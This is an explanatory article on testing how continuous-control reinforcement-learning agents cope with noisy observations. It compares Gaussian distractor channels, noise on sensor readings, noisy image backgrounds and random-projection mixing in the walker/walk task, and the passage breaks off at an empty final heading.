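# Testing the observation robustness of continuous-control agents with Gaussian noise and random projections

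## Agents, observations and noise: the background

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and adjusts itself to increase later rewards. In continuous control, the branch that deals with simulated and real robots, the actions are real numbers such as motor torques. The agent chooses them based on an observation, which is either a list of readings or a camera image. Observations often contain a lot of information that is irrelevant to the task, and observation robustness is an agent's ability to perform the task despite it.

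One way to test observation robustness is to put random numbers into the observation and measure how much reward the agent still collects. The usual choice is Gaussian noise, whose values follow a bell curve. In a harder version, the tester combines the readings and noise into one vector and multiplies it by a fixed random matrix, so that every number the agent receives is a mixture of both. Much of the evidence on such tests comes from one study, *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), which compared seven learning methods across 370 combinations of task and noise. Five of the seven learn a behavioural metric, a distance between observations based on the rewards and transitions that follow them.

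### The control loop in walker/walk

*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) released the simulated bodies and tasks on which Luo and colleagues ran all their tests. A physics engine computes how each body moves. In the walker/walk task, a two-legged figure has to walk at one metre per second with its torso upright. It moves in a vertical plane, so it can tip forwards or backwards but not sideways.

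At each time step the agent receives 24 numbers. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper that uses the same task, lists fourteen for the orientations of the body parts, one for torso height and nine for velocities. The agent outputs six numbers between -1 and 1, which set the torques at the joints. The simulator then advances the simulation by a fraction of a second and returns a reward and the next 24 numbers. Luo and colleagues have the agent choose an action only at every second step and apply each action twice.

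The 24 numbers give an agent enough information to act without memory of earlier steps. Tassa and colleagues designed nearly every task in the suite so that one observation reveals the state of the simulated body. For walker/walk, Luo and colleagues treat these 24 numbers as the task-relevant state s, the part of the environment that determines rewards and how the task evolves.

The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and is the product of two terms: a standing term, which depends on the height and uprightness of the torso, and a movement term, which grows with forward speed. A walker that lunges forward while toppling over therefore earns little. An episode lasts 1000 steps. A fall does not end it early, as *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) specifies for its own walker experiments. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, so it lies between 0 and 1000. Tassa and colleagues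 chose this scale so that results from different tasks could be plotted on the same axis.

A return of 950 means an average reward of 0.95 per step, which is nearly faultless walking. Scores in the middle are harder to interpret, since a return of 500 could come from a walker that shuffles along for the whole episode or from one that walks perfectly for half of it and spends the other half on the ground.

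### How the agent learns

The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In these agents it is a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over actions, and the agent draws each action from this distribution. Luo and colleagues divide the network into parts. The first part, the encoder, turns the observation into an internal representation, which in most of their agents is a list of 50 numbers. The rest of the network receives only this representation.

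With 32 channels of noise alongside the 24 readings, the walker's encoder takes in 56 numbers and puts out 50. That leaves room for all the readings and much of the noise, so the network's size does not force it to discard the noise, and it has to learn to do so in training.

The training algorithm under all seven methods is soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2018. Two smaller networks sit on top of the encoder. The actor produces the distribution over actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes a given action now. Learning then runs in a cycle:

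1. The agent acts and stores a record of what happened: the observation x, the action a, the reward r and the next observation x′. The store holds up to a million records.
2. The algorithm draws 128 records at random, many of them from earlier versions of the policy.
3. For each record it compares the critic's estimate with a better-informed one, namely the reward r plus 0.99 times the critic's estimate for the next observation. It adjusts the critic to shrink the gap.
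4. It adjusts the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly. A bonus for randomness keeps the actor from settling on one action too early, and this bonus is what "soft" refers to.

The discount factor, 0.99, makes a reward 100 decisions away count for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Training therefore aims to maximize the discounted sum of rewards, while testers report the undiscounted sum over the episode. The two sums usually rise together.

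In plain SAC the encoder learns from the same loss as the actor and critic, so it can learn which inputs matter only from reward. Suppose that in one batch of 128 records the seventh noise channel happens to be high whenever the reward is high. The update will then give that channel some weight. The coincidence will probably be gone in the next batch, and over many batches such effects tend to cancel while the real link between posture and reward persists. Luo and colleagues note that reward alone is a weak guide in complex tasks. For this reason, several of the methods they compared add other training signals, such as a self-prediction loss, which trains the agent to predict its own next representation.

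SAC can still do well without such help, reaching an average return of 949 on walker/walk with 32 noise channels, each with a standard deviation of 1. All of these results come from agents built on SAC, though, and Luo and colleagues leave other base algorithms to future work.

### A formal model of a noisy task

Researchers define what counts as irrelevant using a model from *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021). The paper gives the example of an agent walking through a park beside a pond. The agent's camera records the path, but also ducks, ripples and changes in the light. The agent's position matters for the task, but the ducks do not. Efroni and colleagues called the formal model an exogenous block Markov decision process. A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities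 of moving from one state to the next, and "exogenous" means arising from outside.

The full state of the environment, hidden from the agent, is a pair z = (s, ξ), where s is the task-relevant state and ξ (xi) is the noise. In the version Luo and colleagues use, the pair obeys three conditions.

- **Separate evolution.** The next s depends only on the current s and the action a, and the next ξ depends only on the current ξ. In symbols, p(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(ξ′ | ξ).
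- **Irrelevance to reward.** The reward is a function R(s, a), in which ξ does not appear.
- **Block structure.** No observation can arise from two different hidden states, so each observation determines its z.

The model allows the noise to follow its own pattern over time, as ducks do, and the view of it to change as the agent moves. It excludes noise in which the agent's behaviour influences ξ, such as a duck that takes off when the agent comes near, or a joint sensor whose error grows as the motor beside it heats up. Gaussian noise that the tester draws independently at every step is a particularly simple case, because the next ξ does not depend on the current one.

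Since each observation determines z, and z contains s, some function must recover s from the observation. This function, the oracle encoder φ*, inverts the observation to get z = (s, ξ), then drops ξ. For the walker with 24 readings and 32 noise channels, φ* copies the readings and ignores the noise. A programmer who knew the layout could write this in one line, but the agent has to work out the layout from reward.

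Noise of this kind does not push the walker, change its reward or remove any information about its posture. An agent with the oracle encoder could walk as well as in the clean task, so the best achievable return is the same at every noise level. Any drop in return therefore comes from how the agent learned or how it responds to the noise.

This argument depends on the block structure, which a task with only two states can illustrate. Let s be 0 when the walker's foot is in the air and 1 when it is on the ground. If the agent receives the pair (s, ξ), with ξ Gaussian, the first number identifies the state whatever the value of ξ. An oracle encoder therefore exists, and it returns the first number.

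If the agent instead receives only the single number s + ξ, it cannot always recover the state. An observation of 0.5 could come from a raised foot with an error of +0.5 or a planted foot with an error of -0.5, and no function of that number can distinguish the two. If both states are equally common and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, even the best possible guess is wrong about 16% of the time. Weaker noise makes mistakes rarer but cannot eliminate them, because Gaussian errors have no maximum size and the observations from the two states always overlap. This is sensor noise, which is random error on the readings that the agent needs. The model fits only distractor noise, which consists of random numbers supplied beside intact readings.

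A learned encoder can differ from the oracle in two ways, which Efroni and colleagues call under-abstraction and over-abstraction. Under-abstraction keeps irrelevant detail. With ten positions on the path and a thousand arrangements of ducks, an encoder may distinguish 10,000 situations where ten would do. Over-abstraction merges situations that call for different actions. Efroni and colleagues also proved that their algorithm avoids both errors when the number of task-relevant states is finite and the dynamics are nearly deterministic. Luo and colleagues use the same definition of the problem, but the guarantee does not carry over, because the walker's 24 readings vary continuously and SAC is a different algorithm.

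### Training noise and test noise

Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distributions of the training and test data. In a noise test, it is natural to shift the distribution of the noise ξ. Luo and colleagues call evaluation in-distribution when training and testing use the same noise distribution. In out-of-distribution evaluation, the noise distribution changes while the body, starting states and reward stay the same.

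An in-distribution test draws new noise values from the same distribution used in training. An agent trained and tested at a noise level of σ = 1, where σ is the standard deviation in each channel, receives new random numbers at every step, but only about 0.3% of them fall outside the range from -3 to 3. If σ is raised to 4 for the test alone, about 45% do. Training has done very little to shape the encoder's response to such inputs, and a good score at σ = 1 is no evidence of how the encoder will respond to them.

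Of the 370 configurations in the study by Luo and colleagues, 314 are in-distribution. The other 56 are out-of-distribution and all use images. In some of these, for instance, the videos behind the robot differ between training and testing. The tests on lists of readings, including those with random projection, keep the noise distribution the same in training and testing. They measure whether an agent can learn a task amid irrelevant input. A high return in these tests does not show that the agent would cope if the noise changed after training.

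Earlier work on behavioural metrics mostly tested agents only on unseen videos. Luo and colleagues object that this mixes up the ability to ignore the training videos with the ability to generalise to new ones. An agent that scores badly on unseen videos may never have learned to ignore the training videos, or it may have learned to ignore only those. Testing on both training and unseen videos separates the two explanations.

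### Why researchers make their own noise

Testers add artificial noise to observations mainly because they can control it, unlike much of the irrelevant variation that cameras and sensors already supply. With Gaussian noise, the tester sets the number of channels and the standard deviation, changes one while holding the other fixed, and can attribute a change in the return to that setting. Natural video has no comparable settings, and one video differs from the next in brightness, movement and detail all at once.

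A simulator also gives the tester the true state, which must be measured on a real robot. The tester can freeze the walker in one posture, redraw the noise sixteen times and check whether the encoder's output changes. Luo and colleagues do this to compute their denoising factor, a score for how well an encoder filters out noise. The procedure requires pairs of observations that have the same s and differ only in ξ, but a physical robot never repeats a posture exactly.

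Random noise needs no dataset, whereas the video backgrounds in the same study came from 817 training clips and 90 test clips. In the image tasks, Gaussian noise on the background pixels was also the hardest of the six settings. For SAC, the greyscale videos common in earlier work were hardly harder than a clean background. In a web summary of *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo therefore recommends using simple but noisy environments to check whether a method filters anything.

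Unlike independent Gaussian noise, much of the noise outside a simulator persists from one moment to the next. For example, a shadow creeps across the floor, or a sensor drifts over an hour. Efroni and colleagues built their model with such patterns in mind, because a learner can waste effort on predicting them. Independent Gaussian draws contain no such patterns, so an agent can pass the test without ever encountering this problem.

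## Deciding where the noise goes

Papers use "Gaussian noise" for three different tests. A tester can give the agent random numbers as extra inputs alongside the sensor readings, add random errors to the readings, or fill the background of a camera image with random pixels. Only errors on the readings destroy information the agent needs, so a drop in return means something different depending on where the noise was added.

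A paper's wording can be misleading about where the noise is added. Luo and colleagues write that their Gaussian noise simulates "sensor-level randomness", but in their tests that use lists of readings, the agent receives the walker's 24 numbers unaltered.

### Noise beside the readings

In a distractor test the observation gets longer. At each step the tester draws m numbers from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ and attaches them to the task-relevant state:

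x = (s, ξ), with ξ ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here I is the identity matrix, so the channels are independent and equally noisy. With m = 32, the walker's observation grows from 24 numbers to 56.

An oracle encoder exists, so there is also a policy as good as the best noise-free one, and a neural network can represent it easily. A first layer that connects 56 inputs to 256 units has 14,336 weights, 8,192 of which carry noise. Setting those weights to zero removes the noise completely, however large σ is. But training starts from random weights, so at first the noise reaches every unit.

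A high return is evidence that the agent can learn to pick out the relevant inputs from a longer list. Every joint reading in the test was exact, so the return does not show whether the agent could cope with a worn joint sensor.

The design is recent and was first used on much smaller problems than the walker. In *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) used it on Cartpole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They added zero, one or two noise numbers for every number in the state, so the observation had four, eight or twelve numbers. They also made the reward sparse by shrinking the range of pole angles that earns it to 1% of the usual range. SAC solved the sparse task without noise but failed with it. Their own method, which limits the size of the representations and gives the agent a bonus for reaching situations it cannot yet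 predict, still solved the task with noise.

This experiment combined two difficulties, so it cannot show that SAC would fail with noise alone. The same problem is clearer in their Mountain Car results. In that task a car has to climb a hill and the reward is sparse, and every method without the exploration bonus failed even with no noise channels. A tester who wants to measure filtering should first check that the agent can solve the task without noise.

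*Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation* (Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues, 2021) used distractors for another purpose. Its agents learn a model of the environment and then train on the model's predictions. A conventional model learns to predict the entire next observation, distractors included. The proposed alternative adjusts the model according to how well the resulting agent does at the task, so the model isn't penalized for predicting distractors badly. The experiments added varying numbers of distractors with σ = 1 to Cartpole and ran ten random seeds. As the number of distractors grew, returns fell less with the proposed method than with the conventional one. A third model, trained to give correct values for a fixed set of policies, failed whenever there were any distractors. These results concern what a model should predict, and SAC has no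 such model.

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) used the design in their study of self-prediction, *Bridging State and History Representations*. They ran separate experiments on tasks where the current observation suffices and on tasks where the agent needs its history. Luo and colleagues note that this study and the one by Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong varied only the number of noise channels and kept σ small. Luo and colleagues also varied σ, and concluded that adding channels alone is too easy a test for the best method.

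### Noise behind the robot

In the image version, the renderer draws the robot, without noise, over a background of random pixels, which the tester resamples at every step. The background serves as ξ, so this is still distractor noise, but the observation keeps its size because the random pixels replace the original background.

Luo and colleagues give the agent three frames at a time, each 84 by 84 pixels. A single frame would show where the limbs are but not how fast they are moving. With three colour values per pixel, one observation contains 63,504 numbers, compared with 56 in the noisy walker task above.

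Across the 14 image tasks, irrelevant, distracting pixels make up between 92.6% and 99.7% of the image. The share is lowest in the three walker tasks, where the body covers about 520 pixels, and highest in point_mass/easy, where the agent steers a small ball that covers about 20 pixels.

These percentages are a poor guide to difficulty. The agent's task evidently matters more than how much of the picture its body fills. Walker/stand and walker/run have the same share of distracting pixels, yet the average return over all methods and backgrounds was 888 for standing and 286 for running. Cartpole/balance, with 98.3% distracting pixels, was the easiest of the 14 tasks, with an average return of 949.

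Scores from noisy images should be compared with scores from clean images of the same task. An image of this size shows limb positions less precisely than the simulator's readings do, so an agent that sees images may score lower than one that gets the readings, even without noise. Comparing scores from noisy images with scores from the readings would include that difference in the measured effect of the noise.

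A high return with noise only in the background supports the claim that the agent can find the robot when the background changes. It does not show that the agent can handle the grain of a real camera, which also affects the robot's pixels. Adding noise to the whole image tests robustness to sensor noise. This may be a milder test than adding noise to a list of readings, because a limb spans many pixels and an encoder can average over them.

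### Noise on the readings

Sensor noise leaves the length of the observation unchanged. The tester adds a random error to each of the n readings:

o = s + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The task becomes partially observable, meaning the current observation no longer determines the state. The best policy now also depends on earlier observations and actions, and even this policy will usually get a lower return than the best policy in the clean task.

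Earlier readings help because independent errors partly cancel. In the example of the walker's foot, with states 0 and 1 and σ = 0.5, the best guess from one reading was wrong about 16% of the time. If the foot stays where it is for 16 readings and the agent averages them, the variance of the average is 16σ²/16² = σ²/16, so its standard deviation is σ/4 = 0.125. The halfway mark between the two states is then four standard deviations from either state, and the guess is wrong about 3 times in 100,000.

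Averaging works less well on something that moves. At 50 readings per second, 16 readings span 0.3 seconds. If a body moves steadily at one unit per second, their average gives its position 0.15 seconds ago, which is 0.15 units behind. With σ = 0.01, averaging would cut the random error from 0.01 to 0.0025 but add a lag sixty times as large as the remaining random error.

Velocity is harder still. Suppose an agent receives only positions, again at 50 Hz with σ = 0.01, and estimates velocity from two successive readings:

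v ≈ (o₂ − o₁) / 0.02

Each position reading has its own error, with a standard deviation of 0.01 metres, so the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.01, or about 0.014 metres. Dividing by 0.02 seconds gives a velocity error of about 0.71 metres per second, which is 71% of the walker's target speed of one metre per second.

Two readings taken 0.2 seconds apart would reduce the error to 0.071, and a straight line fitted through all eleven readings in that interval would reduce it to 0.048. Both estimates assume that the velocity stays constant for 0.2 seconds, which is unlikely for a leg about to hit the ground.

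A filter deals with this conflict by using knowledge of how the body moves. The standard example is the Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the state. At each step it predicts the next state from the current estimate and the action, then moves this prediction part of the way towards the new reading, further if the prediction is uncertain and less far if the sensor is noisy. If prediction and reading have independent errors of 0.01 each, the filter goes halfway and the error drops to about 0.007. When the motion is linear and all errors are Gaussian, no other method has a smaller average squared error. Walking is not linear, so a tester would need either an approximate version or an agent with a memory, such as a recurrent network or a stack of recent observations, that could learn something equivalent.

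The agents that Luo and colleagues tested on lists of readings act only on the current observation. That suits a distractor test, but under sensor noise it would handicap every method equally, and the scores would partly reflect the agents' lack of memory. Return can fall under sensor noise because information is lost or because the agent uses the remaining information poorly. Training another agent on the output of a good filter can separate these causes. If this agent recovers most of the lost return, the readings still contained enough information and the original agent failed to use it.

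### Sixty-four noisy lidar readings

Sensor noise can also damage the reward if the reward depends on the observation. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) encountered this in a navigation task in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*. Their simulated agent can move or turn, and its lidar measures the distance to surrounding surfaces with 64 readings covering the full circle. The goal is the set of 64 readings that the lidar would return at the target position and orientation.

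The experiment added independent Gaussian noise to every reading during both training and testing, at levels of 2.5%, 5% and 7.5%. One tested method, weighted goal-conditioned supervised learning, imitates the agent's own past trajectories and gives more weight to those with higher reward. The reward is 1 when the observation is within a distance τ = 0.1 of the goal, and 0 otherwise.

This distance combines the errors of all the readings. If each of d readings has an error with standard deviation σ, the observation moves roughly σ√d from its true value. With σ = 0.025 and 64 readings, the shift is 0.025 × 8 = 0.2, twice the threshold, so an agent standing exactly on the goal will usually receive no reward. With four readings, the shift would have been 0.05 and the agent would usually still have received the reward. The shift equals the threshold at 16 readings. Zhang and colleagues report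 that the share of cases earning a reward fell from about 0.64 to about 0.03 at the mildest noise level.

The reward no longer guided the method towards good behaviour, so it improved only marginally at 2.5% noise and failed as the noise grew. The unweighted version, which doesn't use this reward, did no better because the noise also corrupted the goals attached to the trajectories it was imitating. The study's proposed method learned more under mild and moderate noise. It treats two observations as similar if they tend to occur within a few steps of each other, even if the raw distance between them is large. At 7.5% noise, it also made little progress.

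The noisy readings probably still contained much of the information, however, because all 64 depend on only three unknowns, two for position and one for orientation. More readings push noisy observations of the same place further apart, but they also give an estimator more evidence about where that place is. Zhang and colleagues remark that deployed systems normally handle such noise by filtering and estimating the state over time, but the methods in this experiment did neither. The results show how these learning methods behave on raw noisy readings, but not how well a robot with a state estimator would perform.

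The same geometry applies to distractor noise. Two observations of the walker in the same posture, each with 32 fresh noise channels at σ = 1, typically lie about √(2 × 32) = 8 apart. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, this does not affect the reward, because the simulator computes it from the true state. It would affect a reward or a measure of success based on distances between raw observations.

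### Telling which test a study ran

The quickest way to tell where a study put the noise is to check the length of the observation. If the walker's agent receives 24 numbers in the clean task and 56 in the noisy one, the study used distractor noise. If it receives 24 in both, the study almost certainly added the noise to the readings. It is safest to compare the noisy observation with the simulator's own, because some code may pad the clean version with zeros to keep the network the same size.

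In code, a distractor test concatenates two arrays and declares a larger observation space, while a sensor test adds an array of the same shape to the existing one, element by element. For images, the observation's size doesn't distinguish the two tests, so the reader has to look for a mask that keeps noise off the robot's pixels.

Anyone who can run the code can check which entries of the observation receive noise by freezing the simulator in one posture, requesting the observation twice with fresh noise, and subtracting one from the other. Entries whose difference is zero have no noise added.

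| | Distractor noise | Sensor noise | Background pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent receives | (s, ξ) | s + ε | the robot drawn over random pixels |
| Observation length for the walker | 24 + m | 24 | same as for a clean image |
| Entries that differ after a redraw | the m noise channels | all 24 readings | the background only |
| Best attainable return | same as in the clean task | usually lower | same as with a clean background |
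| Claim that a high return supports | the agent learns which inputs matter | the agent copes with inaccurate readings at the tested σ | the agent finds the robot against a changing background |

Readers can sometimes infer from the evaluation procedure where the noise was added. *MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests controllers for a simulated human body with 416 muscles on 22 tasks. Its robustness evaluation includes Gaussian observation noise at five scales from 0 to 0.10. A trained network accepts a fixed number of inputs, so a tester cannot attach new channels during evaluation. A sweep like this, which raises the noise from zero on a trained controller, therefore suggests that the noise was added to the existing readings.

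The same benchmark perturbs actions and muscle strength in separate sweeps. This is useful because noise on the motor commands changes what the body does but leaves the observation accurate. However, the overall robustness score averages the three kinds of perturbation with equal weight, so a controller that tolerates weak muscles but fails with noisy observations could get the same score as one that does the reverse. Readers interested in observation robustness therefore need the results of the observation sweep by itself.

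Comparisons between kinds of noise need similar care. Zhang and colleagues found that noise on the actions did more damage than noise on the lidar "at matched levels", but the levels match only as percentages. A level of 2.5% means an error of that size in every lidar reading at every step, whereas for the actions it means a 2.5% chance that a random action replaces the chosen one.

The redraw test fails in one case, when the tester joins the state and noise into one vector and multiplies it by a random matrix. Every number in the observation then changes after a redraw, as it does under sensor noise, even though an invertible matrix destroys no information. The observation's length still distinguishes this case from sensor noise, because the walker's observation has 56 numbers instead of 24.

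## Mixing state and noise with a random projection

In a plain distractor test, 24 of the walker's 56 inputs are clean, and the agent only has to learn which ones. Random projection leaves no clean inputs, because it makes every input a mixture of state and noise. Similarly, if two people are talking in a room with two microphones, each microphone picks up both voices, but someone who knows how loudly each voice reaches each microphone can cancel one of them.

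### Building the observation

Luo and colleagues build the observation in four steps:

1. At the start of a run, draw a square matrix A with n + m rows and columns. Each entry comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_A and variance σ_A². For the walker, A is 56 by 56 and has 3,136 entries.
2. Check that A has full rank, meaning that no row is a combination of the other rows. A then has an inverse, A⁻¹.
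3. Keep A fixed for the rest of the run.
4. At each time step, draw fresh noise ξ, join it to the state to form z = (s, ξ), and give the agent x = Az.

The rank check is mostly a guard against programming errors, since a matrix of independent Gaussian entries has full rank with probability 1.

A case with one state number and one noise number can be worked by hand. Let the rows of A be (2, 1) and (1, 1). The agent then receives

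x₁ = 2s + ξ and x₂ = s + ξ.

Suppose s = 1, meaning a foot is on the ground, and ξ = -0.4. The observation is (1.6, 0.6). An agent can't determine the state from the first number alone, because a raised foot (s = 0) with ξ = 1.6 would also give 1.6. The rows of A⁻¹ are (1, -1) and (-1, 2), so the first row gives s = x₁ - x₂ = 1. If the foot stays on the ground and the next noise value is 2, the observation becomes (4, 3), but x₁ - x₂ is still 1.

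Each input alone looks like a noisy sensor reading, but the two together determine the state because the same ξ enters both and subtraction removes it exactly. Independent errors on two sensors would not cancel this way.

For the walker, the first 24 rows of A⁻¹ form a 24-by-56 matrix B that recovers the state from the observation, with s = Bx. B is the oracle encoder for this task, and a neural network can represent it easily. If W is the first layer of a policy that takes the unmixed vector z, then WA⁻¹ produces the same activations from x. Every policy available in the plain distractor test is therefore also available here, and the best attainable return is the same.

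### Learning to cancel the noise

Without projection, a first layer of 256 units removes the noise by setting 8,192 weights to zero, 32 for each unit. With projection, each unit still has to satisfy 32 conditions, but each condition involves all 56 of its weights, which must make the noise cancel in the weighted sum. The agent doesn't know A, so it must find these weights from reward and, in some methods, from predicting its own next representation.

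The two-number example shows why this takes longer. Suppose the agent is replaced with a linear predictor that estimates s as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, starts with both weights at zero and learns by gradient descent on the squared error. Both s and ξ have mean 0 and variance 1. Without projection, the first step moves the weights along (1, 0), which is the right direction, so one step of a suitable size solves the problem.

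With projection, the first step moves the weights along (2, 1), because those are the coefficients of s in the two inputs. The prediction is then proportional to 2x₁ + x₂ = 5s + 3ξ, which is noisy. The correct weights are (1, -1), so later steps have to remove the noise that the first step introduced. With the step size set to suit the direction in which the inputs vary most, the remaining error takes about 32 steps to halve. A reinforcement-learning agent faces a harder problem than this predictor, because it isn't given the true s.

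The delay arises because A, a Gaussian matrix, stretches some directions much more than others. If A were a rotation, every input would still contain both state and noise, but gradient descent would again solve the example in one step.

A tester can use this fact to separate the two effects by running the same task with no projection, with a random rotation and with a Gaussian matrix. The rotation may still reduce performance in practice. Luo and colleagues train with Adam, an optimizer that sets the step size for each weight separately. Separate step sizes can help when noise has its own channels, but they help less once every channel mixes state and noise.

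### How badly a Gaussian matrix distorts

The condition number κ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, divided by the smallest. A rotation has κ = 1, and the matrix in the example has κ ≈ 6.9. Recovering the state requires amplifying whatever A shrank, so more uneven stretching requires weights that are larger and set more precisely relative to each other.

A full-rank matrix can have an arbitrarily large κ. For example, a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.001) passes the rank check, but recovering s requires computing 1001x₁ - 1000x₂, so an error of 0.001 in x₁ would shift the answer by about 1.

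Alan Edelman derived the standard result for random matrices in 1988. For an N-by-N matrix of independent Gaussian entries with mean 0, the probability that κ is below tN approaches exp(-2/t - 2/t²) as N grows. At N = 56, this gives a median κ of about 206. Roughly one matrix in nine has κ above 1,000, and roughly one in ninety has κ above 10,000.

At κ = 206, the projection loses almost no information, because single-precision arithmetic has relative rounding errors of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which a factor of 206 raises to only about 10⁻⁵. But it can slow learning. In the linear example, the time to learn the slowest direction grows with κ², and at κ = 206 and σ = 1 the error in that direction would take about 29,000 steps to halve. An encoder with several layers, trained with Adam, won't follow this figure closely, but it still has to find weights that undo the distortion.

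### Scrambling without added noise

Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on mixing alone in *When does Self-Prediction help?* They multiplied observations by an invertible matrix without mixing in any noise. Their theory covers linear encoders and a fixed policy, and compares losses for self-prediction, value estimation and reconstruction of the next observation.

In the self-prediction and value losses, the matrix O appears only as a product with the encoder Φ, so if Φ is a solution for the original observations, O⁻¹Φ is a solution for the scrambled ones. Reconstruction lacks this property because O also changes the target. Voelcker and colleagues therefore expected scrambling to harm self-prediction less than reconstruction. They warned that the argument assumes infinitely small learning steps, and that with real step sizes the conditioning of O can change the result.

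Voelcker and colleagues tested the prediction on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games played on a 10-by-10 grid, with 30 random seeds. Each entry of the matrix was 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, so each new input was the sum of a random subset of about a fifth of the old ones. They checked that the matrix was invertible, and they limited its norm so that the values would fit in the replay buffer.

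Scrambling hurt every method badly. Self-prediction recovered more of the original performance than the alternatives in at least two games, Seaquest and Freeway, and the baseline with no extra loss seemed to do worst. The theory therefore held only in part. One reason is that these agents had a convolutional layer, which detects patterns among neighbouring cells, and the matrix destroys that spatial arrangement. The walker's encoder has no such layer, so the MinAtar results may overstate how much mixing would hurt it.

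Voelcker and colleagues also ran this earlier test on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, with fully connected encoders, although Luo and colleagues describe it as a test in discrete domains. Across their experiments on these tasks, Voelcker and colleagues found that self-prediction generally did better than in MinAtar. They used ten seeds and cautioned that this might be too few.

They tested the effect of the matrix separately from the effect of extra noise channels. The projection tests by Luo and colleagues, by contrast, all include 32 noise channels. Returns in those tests fell sharply as σ rose, and a run with the matrix but no noise would show how much of the difficulty comes from the matrix alone.

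### Noise level and input size

Raising σ in a projected test also makes all the inputs larger. If the state numbers have variance 1 and the entries of A have mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of an input averages n + mσ² over draws of A. For the walker at σ = 8, that is 24 + 32 × 64 = 2,072, or a standard deviation of about 45. The table gives the values for the five noise levels that Luo and colleagues used. The assumed variances are illustrative, since the walker's real readings differ in scale.

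| Noise level σ | Standard deviation of each input | Share of input variance due to the state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 95% |
| 1 | 7.5 | 43% |
| 2 | 12.3 | 16% |
| 4 | 23.2 | 4.5% |
| 8 | 45.5 | 1.2% |

In the plain distractor test, the noise channels grow with σ but the 24 readings keep their size. With the random projection, every input grows with σ. A drop in return between σ = 0.2 and σ = 8 could therefore come from the smaller share of state in each input, or from the inputs being nine times as large. The size of Adam's steps barely depends on the scale of the gradient, so the same change in the weights shifts the signal into a hidden unit about nine times as far at σ = 8 as at σ = 0.2.

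Luo and colleagues added LayerNorm to the agents in this test. LayerNorm rescales a representation to a standard mean and spread, but they placed it at the encoder's output, so the large inputs pass through the earlier layers first.

Dividing every input by √(n + mσ²) would separate the two explanations. The inputs would then have a standard deviation of about 1 at every noise level, but the state's share of them would still fall as in the table. At σ = 8, the state's contribution to a rescaled input would have a standard deviation of only 0.11. The division multiplies A by a constant, so it changes neither invertibility nor κ. If returns recover after rescaling, input size was the problem; otherwise, the agent has trouble finding a weak signal.

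A tester should not go further and whiten the inputs, which makes them uncorrelated with equal variance. Whitening undoes the uneven stretching by A, but it also rescales the noise to variance 1, whatever σ was. The agent would then face nearly the same problem at σ = 0.2 and σ = 8, apart from a rotation.

### Projections that lose information

Elsewhere in machine learning, "random projection" usually means a matrix with fewer rows than columns, which compresses the data. The usual justification is the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. Under this lemma, a random projection can preserve all the distances among N points to within a fraction ε using a number of dimensions proportional to log(N)/ε², regardless of how many dimensions the data originally had.

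*The Effect of Intrinsic Dimension on Learning a Mahalanobis Metric under Compression* (2023) analyses learning a distance function from data compressed with a Gaussian matrix. Compressing the data to fewer dimensions improves the bound on generalisation error but worsens the bound on how much the training error increases.

In a noise test, compression can make the state unrecoverable. For example, reducing (s, ξ) to the single number s + ξ turns distractor noise into sensor noise. The walker has 24 readings and 32 noise channels. After a random projection to 32 or fewer numbers, no linear combination of those numbers is free of noise. A projection to 40 numbers leaves eight noise-free combinations, but determining 24 separate readings takes 24 combinations, which requires 56 numbers. Because the walker's readings overlap somewhat, a nonlinear encoder might manage with slightly fewer, but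 below some size the best attainable return falls.

Preserving distances does not prevent a random projection from mixing state and noise. The distance between two observations includes the noise, and a Johnson-Lindenstrauss projection preserves that part as faithfully as the rest. Readers should therefore check the shape of a paper's projection matrix before treating a lower return as a failure to filter out noise.

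### What to report about the matrix

Luo and colleagues denote the mean and variance of the entries by μ_A and σ_A² but don't give either value in their text or hyperparameter table, so anyone repeating the test needs to get them from the code.

The variance sets the size of the inputs, so the standard deviations in the table above hold only if the variance is 1. When the mean is 0, changing the variance does not affect κ. A nonzero mean gives all the inputs a shared component, which A stretches far more than the rest. With a variance of 1, raising the mean from 0 to 1 would increase the largest stretching factor from about 15 to about 57 and make κ nearly four times as large. The binary matrix of Voelcker and colleagues has a mean of 0.2, so it also gives the inputs a shared component.

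A report should also state how often the matrix changes. In their slides, *Understanding Effectiveness of Learning Behavioral Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues specify one A for each run. They use 12 seeds for each combination of task and noise, so each average return covers 12 matrices. If the entries have mean 0, there is about a three in four chance that at least one of the 12 has κ above 1,000. Part of the spread between seeds may then come from an ill-conditioned matrix.

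Recording κ for every run would show whether returns tend to be lower when the matrix is badly conditioned. Using the same 12 matrices for every method would prevent a lucky draw from favoring one method over another. Training several agents on each matrix would show how much of the spread in returns comes from the matrix.

Training and evaluation should use the same matrix A, and a report should confirm that they do. In the in-distribution tests by Luo and colleagues, the two environments are identical, including the matrix. Programs often create the evaluation environment separately and with another seed, which can easily give it a different A. Luo and colleagues also run ten environments in parallel, and all ten need the same matrix. Saving A with the trained agent and checking that A⁻¹x returns the simulator's true state helps prevent a mismatch in both cases.

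### Testing with a new matrix

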